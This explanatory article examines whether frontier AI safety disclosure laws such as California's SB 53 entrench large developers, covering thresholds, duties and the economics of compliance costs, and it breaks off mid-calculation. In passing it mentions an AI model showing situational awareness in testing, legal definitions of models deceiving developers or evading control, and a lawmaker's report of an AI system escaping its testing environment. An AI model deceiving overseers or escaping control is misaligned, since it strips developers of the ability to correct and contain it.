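# Do safety disclosure requirements for frontier AI models entrench large developers?

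## The dispute and the terms it uses

Safety disclosure requirements for AI are laws that make developers of the most capable models publish or report how they assess severe risks, what their tests found and which serious incidents occurred. Several such laws now exist, including California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025. Supporters want outsiders to learn what a handful of companies know about their own products. Critics think the requirements protect those companies, since a firm with thousands of employees can write safety reports more easily than a start-up can. The dispute is about *entrenchment*, a lasting competitive advantage that a rule gives established firms over newcomers, whether or not anyone intended it.

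An exchange in October 2025 brought most of the positions into the open. On 13 October Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the text of a conference talk, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He called today's AI systems "a real and mysterious creature", more grown than made, and wrote that he was "deeply afraid". Some of his evidence came from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, which showed a jump in signs of situational awareness. The model sometimes acted as though it knew that it was a tool. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, on users' mental health and on misaligned systems (those whose goals depart from what people want of them), so that a transparency regime would already exist when a crisis came. He also remarked that a public crisis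 gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to use a crisis to win broader regulation.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, answered on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit and against the public interest. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also reported his second charge, that the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

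Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress on a national law, and that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He compared disclosure to labels on food and medicine.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied more fully on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it offered no federal rule in their place. He also said that harming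 start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

The argument from customers is weaker than it looks, because only start-ups that train competing models, and so take business from Anthropic, could be victims of entrenchment in the market for models. Start-ups that build applications on Claude are Anthropic's customers, not its rivals in that market. The revenue exemption does protect a rival as long as its revenue stays below the threshold.

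### Effect, motive and evidence

In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's fuller accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt stringent rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and so removes competition from start-ups and open-source models. This accusation combines at least three claims that need different evidence.

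The dispute involves three claims. The first, about *effect*, is that disclosure rules raise costs more for rivals than for large developers. Compliance budgets, release delays and the record of firms entering the market help test this claim. The second, about *motive*, is that large developers seek the rules for that reason. Lobbying records and internal documents would help test this, but compliance budgets would not. The third, about *evidence*, is that the safety findings developers publish are advertising and readers should discount them. To check this, someone outside the company has to repeat the tests, or at least find out which results the company left unpublished.

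Any one of these can hold while the other two fail, as some invented cases show.

A disclosure rule can put a smaller developer at a disadvantage even when nobody intended it and the reports don't help the larger one sell its models. In a hypothetical case, a legislature requires a long safety report with every new model. The largest developer fought the bill because its reports expose failures that put customers off. It complies using its existing staff, while a rival with twelve employees hires two specialists and releases its model three months late.

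A large developer can have the motive critics suspect without gaining an advantage from a disclosure requirement. Suppose it lobbies for mandatory safety reports in the hope of slowing its competitors down. The legislature exempts small firms, and the bigger competitors already write such reports because their corporate customers ask for them, so nobody's costs change. The developer's own reports are accurate and rather unflattering.

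Suppose only the evidence is suspect. A developer announces that its new model can break into almost any computer network. It ran ten tests but published only the one that supports this claim, and its sales staff send the report to every large bank. The developer opposes all disclosure bills, and the one that passes requires only a form that any company can complete in an afternoon. The finding is advertising, even though the developer never wanted the law and the law burdens no rival.

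Participants in the dispute have not kept claims about motive separate from claims about effect. Gizmodo read Sacks's post as a charge about motive, that Anthropic was cynically posing as the pro-regulation company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summed up the charge as the view that talk of AI safety is a "mere commercial tactic". He rejected it, judging from years of assessing what companies say that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". His impression of two people is some evidence about motive but very little about effect. Albergotti also cites Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who grants that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but thinks the company still profits from how it frames the problem.

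Sacks later softened his claim about motive. Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he was leaving his White House post to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On a podcast the following day, he said that Anthropic might have acted from ideology, without any wish to shut out competitors, according to a paraphrase by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site hostile to Anthropic's position. He still called the result a form of regulatory capture, because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, also argues that capture would follow whatever Amodei's motivations are.

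Without a claim about motive, "entrenchment" is a better word than "capture." The choice of word also affects what evidence would answer the charge, since a charge of entrenchment would stand even if Clark were proven entirely sincere. Proof that SB 53 costs small firms nothing would still leave open whether a safety report is credible.

Showing that a rule entrenches large developers would not settle whether the rule is worth having. Kahn concedes that restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, but he thinks the public is better off with the rules. He notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His comparison does not establish how large the disadvantage is in AI, where a new firm must raise far more money than a new restaurant.

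### Models, weights and system cards

An AI *model* is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights start as random values. Training then adjusts them repeatedly, with each adjustment meant to bring the model's predictions slightly closer to the text or images in its training data.

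*Training computation* is the total amount of arithmetic that this takes. Laws count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For a model that uses all of its weights on every piece of text, engineers estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 uses that figure to mark off *frontier models*, the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Training computation is a convenient measure for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

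Computation on this scale takes a great many specialised chips, which a newcomer has to pay for whatever the law requires. Amodei relied on this point when the dispute resumed in August 2026, writing on X that AI tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, not because of regulation. The scaling laws are the observed regularity that models improve predictably as developers use more computation and data to train them. Amodei has an interest in making this argument, but it does affect how one can test for entrenchment. The fact that only a few firms can build frontier models does not show that disclosure rules protect them. A critic has to show that the rules add noticeably to a barrier that was already very high.

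Whoever has a copy of the weights, and enough chips, can run the model. Developers differ in what they hand over:

| Kind of model | What outsiders get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through a service that the developer or a partner runs | Send inputs and receive outputs, on the provider's terms |
| Open-weight | The weights, to download | Run the model on their own machines and modify it |
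| Open-source | The weights, the code and enough information on the training data | Study how the developer made the model, and rebuild it |

In political debate, people often use "open source" for both of the lower rows. The difference matters for disclosure because a company can release its weights without disclosing its training data or safety tests. Developers also have more control over closed models, which they can monitor for misuse, change or switch off. They cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

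A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a model. It typically outlines how the developer trained the model and reports how well the model did on tests of ability and whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. It also covers how the model behaved in tests for deception or bias, and which safeguards the developer added before release. A *frontier AI framework* sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk across all its models, including what the developer will do if a test turns out badly.

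Publishers of system cards have a good deal of choice about what to stress. Clark cited the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for an alarming result, the jump in situational awareness. Eight days later, Amodei cited the same card, along with another, in a statement as proof of rapid progress towards political neutrality. Both results may well be accurate, but a reader who knew only the first would have a very different idea of the model from one who knew only the second.

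### Disclosure and other kinds of rule

Under a pure disclosure requirement a developer may release any model it likes, provided that it publishes the required information and does so truthfully. Four other instruments often come up in the same arguments:

- Licensing forbids a developer to release a model, or in some versions to train it, until an authority has given permission.
- Mandatory testing obliges a developer to put a model through specified tests, and may attach consequences to a bad result.
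- Auditing has someone outside the company examine whether its safety claims are true and whether it follows its own procedures.
- Liability makes a developer pay, usually after a court case, for harm that its model has caused.

Much of the criticism of Anthropic concerns licensing and mandatory testing. On the March 2026 podcast, Sacks objected to licensing as a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on another episode and Amodei replied, Sacks warned of "a DMV for AI", referring to the American office that licenses drivers and registers cars and is known for its long queues. He wrote that models would wait in line for testing and approval while China adopted no such constraints. The Washington Examiner also objects to mandatory testing, arguing that only wealthy companies could afford independent safety tests.

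A law that requires only publication creates no queue, so these objections do not apply to it as they stand. Critics can reply that disclosure is a first step, and Anthropic's own proposals give that reply some support. In the August post, Amodei endorsed government testing of frontier models before release, and of open-weight models as they approach the frontier. He added that the tests Anthropic favours would help challengers because they would be stricter for the leading models than for those behind them. Whether they would help is a separate question about testing laws, and the cost of a testing regime is poor evidence of the cost of publishing a report.

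### Who the incumbents are

An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market, and an *entrant* is one trying to join it or catch up. The American incumbents among frontier model developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company). Anthropic now clearly belongs on this list, even if it did not a few years ago. Amodei put its revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year in October 2025. By August 2026 the rate was $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report, cited by Kahn, that relied on unnamed sources. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion that May. Strong demand for its coding tools accounts for part of that growth, so these figures alone are weak evidence about whether SB 53 has helped the company.

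The incumbents did not act together in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". Musk sided with Sacks in a one-word post. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, is a partner at an investment firm that holds a stake in the company. Both sides have financial interests, and these do not correspond closely to developer size.

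Some very large companies also gain from open weights. Meta has released many of its models this way. It loses little by this because it earns its money from advertising, and free models push down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for access to theirs. Nvidia is an incumbent in a different market, the chips that developers use to train and run models. Every organisation that downloads a model needs hardware to run it on, and thousands of such organisations would leave Nvidia less dependent on a few giant customers. In August 2026 Amodei argued, without naming either company, that open weights shift power towards whoever has the most computation and chips, which he took to be roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware makers. A rule that held back open-weight models could therefore hurt both small developers and two of the richest companies in the industry.

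## What the disclosure laws require and whom they cover

A disclosure law can burden small rivals directly only if it applies to them. Three American states have enacted such laws: California with SB 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act imposes related duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Six members of Congress from both parties have proposed a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, which would displace much of the state legislation.

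New York and Illinois adopted most of California's wording. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws a de facto national standard because the developers they cover will operate their models in these states and nationwide.

### Coverage thresholds

All of these rules sort developers by the computation behind their models. The American ones also look at money.

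| Law and category | Training computation | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | None |
| California, New York and Illinois: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
| EU: general-purpose model | About 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | The model generates text or speech, or turns text into images or video |
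| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): large frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

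Under the state laws, a company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties if none of its models passes 10^26 FLOP. A company with no revenue is still a frontier developer if it has a model above that threshold, though not a large one. Amodei's statement that SB 53 exempts companies below the revenue threshold therefore slightly overstates the exemption, since those with big enough models avoid the heavier duties but still have a few lighter ones.

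The computation counted toward the threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Coverage can begin before the model exists, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Under California's and New York's definitions, only computation that the company itself has used or intends to use counts, so a start-up that makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model seems to fall outside them.

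A developer's revenue includes the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with twenty employees would count as large if a big technology company controlled it. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control would not be included.

### What California requires

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), centres on *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help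 with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes effects on jobs and most effects on users' mental health, so SB 53 provides only part of the data that Clark asked for in his talk.

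A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

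SB 53 does not prescribe what standards a framework should contain, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. (Singer was a lead writer of the state report whose principles the law draws on.) But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so SB 53 requires slightly more than publication. This also makes a vague framework legally safer than a precise one, which is a poor incentive if the aim is to inform outsiders.

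The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer has to include seven items:

- the address of its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

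Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developers took under their frameworks. A system card containing this information is enough.

Some published guides misstate which duties apply to which tier of developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists risk assessments among the things every frontier developer must publish, but the statute requires them only from large ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but the statute imposes it on all frontier developers, and the National Law Review describes it that way too.

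Some information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

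The threshold for a reportable incident is high. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if death or bodily injury results. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives the developer to get around controls, the developer must report it when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

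Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No outside body routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary.

Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalty, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about 0.003% for one with $30 billion.

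A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law, but the penalty clause does not cover it. The law also forbids all frontier developers, including smaller ones, from retaliating against employees who work on safety incidents and report serious dangers or violations. Those employees can sue if they face retaliation.

California's legislature wrote into the law that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change. If computation gets cheaper and the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, more small companies will cross it.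 The revenue condition would still exempt them from the framework and risk summary requirements.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed RAISE in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The version the legislature first passed prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that this version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits the prohibition and sets much lower fines.

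The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the old test for large developers with one based on revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This helps entrants, because a start-up may spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on chips years before it earns a similar amount.

New York's law requires nearly the same published documents as California's and allows redactions on nearly the same grounds. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires only a description of their approach. Confidential reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for their academic research on AI.

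New York also requires every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with this office, naming its major owners and contact persons, and to pay a share of the office's running costs. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to business registration than to licensing, because the office does not examine the model before the developer files and the act has no approval step. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

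Smaller developers have more reason to watch the office's rulemaking power, because the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements and the act does not limit these to large developers.

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the annual audit to large developers, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The grounds for redaction are the same as California's. Large developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, file a disclosure statement every year and pay a share of the state's costs. The state's emergency management agency receives incident reports and summaries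 of internal risk, and the attorney general also receives the incident reports.

| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum civil penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
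| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and all three reserve the penalties in the table for large developers. From 2027, a small developer operating in all three would in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline for incidents, so California's fifteen-day deadline would be of little use to it.

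### The European rules

The AI Act has no revenue threshold, and it requires developers of the most capable models to manage their risks as well as report on them. Its lightest duties apply to general-purpose models, which the European Commission identifies using about 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a guide. Providers of these models must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they are classified as having systemic risk.

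A model has *systemic risk* under the act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its infrastructure secure.

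A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk should prepare two main documents: a framework for managing risk, and a report on each model that includes their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

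Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's note, groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. The grouping is fair if "disclose" includes disclosure to a regulator. California's law requires more public disclosure about catastrophic risk than the AI Act does.

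Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code can require providers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, so European regulators should hear of events that California's definition of an incident leaves out.

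Developers that do not sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the act. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's maximum fine is larger relative to turnover for small companies. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €50 million in annual turnover could therefore be fined 30% of it. The Commission must set fines in proportion, and may well never seek the maximum from a small developer. Still, a small developer could face such a fine in the EU, whereas the state laws penalise only companies above a revenue threshold.

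### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Sponsors introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, calls it "a targeted bill" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company falls into a tier only if it meets thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development. The revenue threshold for large developers is nominally a tenth of California's, but the real difference is greater because the bill adds up revenue over 36 months. A company averaging about $17 million a year would qualify if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development in that time.

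This would bring in well-funded start-ups that count as small under the state laws. It could also leave out some companies that those laws count as large. For example, a developer with a frontier model, $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would be a large frontier developer in California but fall in the lowest federal tier.

The duties rise with the tier, as the sponsors explain in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*:

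- All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model.
- Large frontier developers would also publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department, undergo an annual compliance audit and report catastrophic risks from their models, including those from internal use.
- Very large frontier developers would in addition have to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that assesses whether their safety measures are adequate.

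Developers in the lowest tier would probably face more requirements than under state law. According to the summary, their transparency reports would cover capabilities and risk assessments, which the states do not require of small frontier developers. The department would set minimum requirements for the framework by regulation, so developers would have less freedom than under SB 53. They could redact information on grounds similar to California's, and could also redact mechanisms that prevent risks.

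The bill would also make more incidents reportable, including theft of model weights and loss of control, even if nobody was injured. Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor, said in the announcement that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. An escape like that could be reportable under the bill simply as a loss of control, whereas the state laws cover an escape without injuries only if it involved a certain kind of deception or caused catastrophic harm.

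Developers that break the transparency rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the sponsors' summary mentions no exception for small frontier developers. Apart from its disclosure rules, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

An official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and aim to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The power to raise thresholds gives entrants some protection if cheaper computation would otherwise bring more of them under the rule. But Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below 10^26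 FLOP, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

### Four developers under these rules

Suppose a closed laboratory earns $30 billion a year, has spent $20 billion on AI development in three years and offers a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in America and Europe. Every duty in SB 53 already applies to it. From 2027 it must also file statements in New York and Illinois and meet the 72-hour deadline, and from 2028 it needs an annual audit. The EU classifies its model as having systemic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would put the laboratory in the highest tier. No exemption in any of these laws applies to it, and it is the kind of company that critics accuse of wanting them.

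In California, a start-up with $50 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model using just over 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report with the seven basic items, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. The transparency report would probably fit on one page. The start-up does not need a framework, risk summaries or quarterly reports. New York and Illinois will require faster incident reports, but no filing fee or audit.

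Europe treats the same start-up much more strictly. Its model is ten times over the EU's threshold, so if the start-up offers the model there, it has the same basic duties as the closed laboratory. In America, the FRONTIER Act would leave the start-up in the lowest tier unless it had spent $1 billion on AI development within 36 months, in which case it would need a framework and an annual audit. The claim that disclosure rules burden small frontier developers is weak for the current state laws, but more plausible for the EU's rules and perhaps for the federal bill.

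A small laboratory that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties as a frontier developer under the state laws and would have none under the bill, because the American threshold is five times as high. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, such a model could have 300 billion weights and 11 trillion tokens of training data. If the model is generative AI available to Californians, the laboratory must still post documentation about its training data under an older California law, which is mentioned in the legislative digest printed with SB 53. In Europe the model is at twice the threshold for systemic risk, so the laboratory must notify the Commission and either win an exception or comply in full.

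A Chinese company with $2 billion in revenue that offers a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP to customers in New York, California and Illinois would have the duties of a large frontier developer in all three states. None of the thresholds depends on nationality, and New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. However, a state may struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets. The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce". The EU's rules also apply to foreign providers that put a model on the European market, and these providers must generally appoint a representative in the EU.

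Sacks's complaint that China adopts no such constraints therefore holds for what Chinese developers do at home, but not for those that sell frontier models to Americans. A developer that gets good results with less than 10^26 FLOP is exempt from the American laws, whether it is foreign or American.

### Companies covered and enforcement to date

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (June 2025), from a firm that tracks state legislation, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers that the original RAISE bill would cover. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers that the Illinois law covers. Both lists are commentators' judgements, and neither includes a start-up.

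Estimates of training computation suggest narrower coverage when SB 53 passed. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that, according to outside analysts, only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were below it, although a US government centre had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and to attempts to bypass their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

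SB 53 does not require California to publish a list of covered companies. New York and Illinois must publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed statements, so some of the covered companies will be publicly identified after those states' laws take effect in 2027. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

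By early October 2026, only SB 53 and the EU's rules could have led to penalties, and neither appears to have led to a public one. The European Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for two months. In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His investigation of xAI concerned nonconsensual sexually explicit images, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover.

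## Compliance cost as a barrier to entry

A *barrier to entry* is a cost that an entrant must bear and that incumbents escape or carry more easily. The argument that disclosure laws create one runs as follows:

1. Most of the cost of complying is fixed, so a developer pays about the same amount whatever its size.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small developer's money than of a large one's.
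3. Entrants are smaller than incumbents.
4. Therefore a disclosure law puts entrants at a disadvantage.

The second step is arithmetic, and the third is usually true, although an entrant can be a new division of a very rich company. How much of the cost is fixed depends on the duty. One frontier AI framework covers all of a company's models, so its cost hardly varies with the company's size. But a developer writes a transparency report for every new model and an incident report for every incident, so those costs rise with the number of models and incidents.

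The conclusion also follows only if the law applies to the entrant and the cost is large enough to change what the entrant or its investors decide. The premises establish neither condition. A ten-dollar fee, for example, is a bigger burden for a small firm than for a large one, but it wouldn't keep anyone out of the market.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

Large developers pay for compliance too, so anyone who suspects them of wanting disclosure laws has to explain what they would get in return. Economists have an explanation, which they call *raising rivals' costs*. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If something makes it more expensive for the fringe to supply each additional customer, the small firms sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for what it sells.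 It profits if

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the price at which it can still sell its original output, and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost.

Suppose a rule costs a developer with 100 million subscribers $5 million a year, or 5 cents per subscriber, but costs its smaller rivals a dollar per subscriber. The rivals take on fewer customers, which lets the large developer charge each of its subscribers 20 cents more a year. The increase brings in $20 million, which is $15 million more than the rule costs the developer.

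Salop and Scheffman considered raising rivals' costs a more credible strategy than selling below cost to ruin a competitor, because the dominant firm does not have to lose money first and can gain even if its rivals survive. They listed government regulation among the possible means, and wrote that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

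Their economic model is a poor fit for safety reports. It works through rivals' marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, but a safety report costs the same whether an AI model has a thousand users or a million. A small developer that has already paid for its report has no reason to serve fewer people because of that expense.

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) examines a case that fits disclosure requirements better, in which every firm's fixed costs rise. It shows that a firm can gain even if its own costs rise as much as its rivals' or more, but only if a rival leaves the market or decides not to enter.

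A hypothetical example shows how much a rule would have to cost to drive out a competitor. Before fixed costs, a firm earns $360 million if it has the market to itself, $160 million if it shares the market with one rival and $90 million if it shares with two. Fixed costs are $100 million per firm. Two firms can then operate, each with a profit of $60 million, and a third would lose $10 million by entering. To drive out one of the two, a rule would have to add $60 million to each firm's fixed costs. The survivor's profit would then rise from $60 million to $200 million, so it would be willing to bear the extra cost. A rule that costs each firm $5 million would drive out neither and would reduce each firm's profit to $55 million.

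If fixed costs are $88 million instead, a third firm can enter and expect a profit of $2 million. The $5 million rule then keeps it out, and the other two firms each earn $67 million rather than $2 million. A small fixed cost can therefore have a large effect on competition, but only when entry is barely worthwhile for some firm. Critics of disclosure laws would need to show that some of the developers the laws cover are in that position.

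### A worked example

A compliance cost of $5 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 1% for a company with $500 million. Relative to revenue, the cost is a hundred times larger for the smaller company, though 1% is still modest.

Revenue is a bad measure for a start-up that has hardly any, so it helps to compare the $5 million with the cost of training. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

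10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

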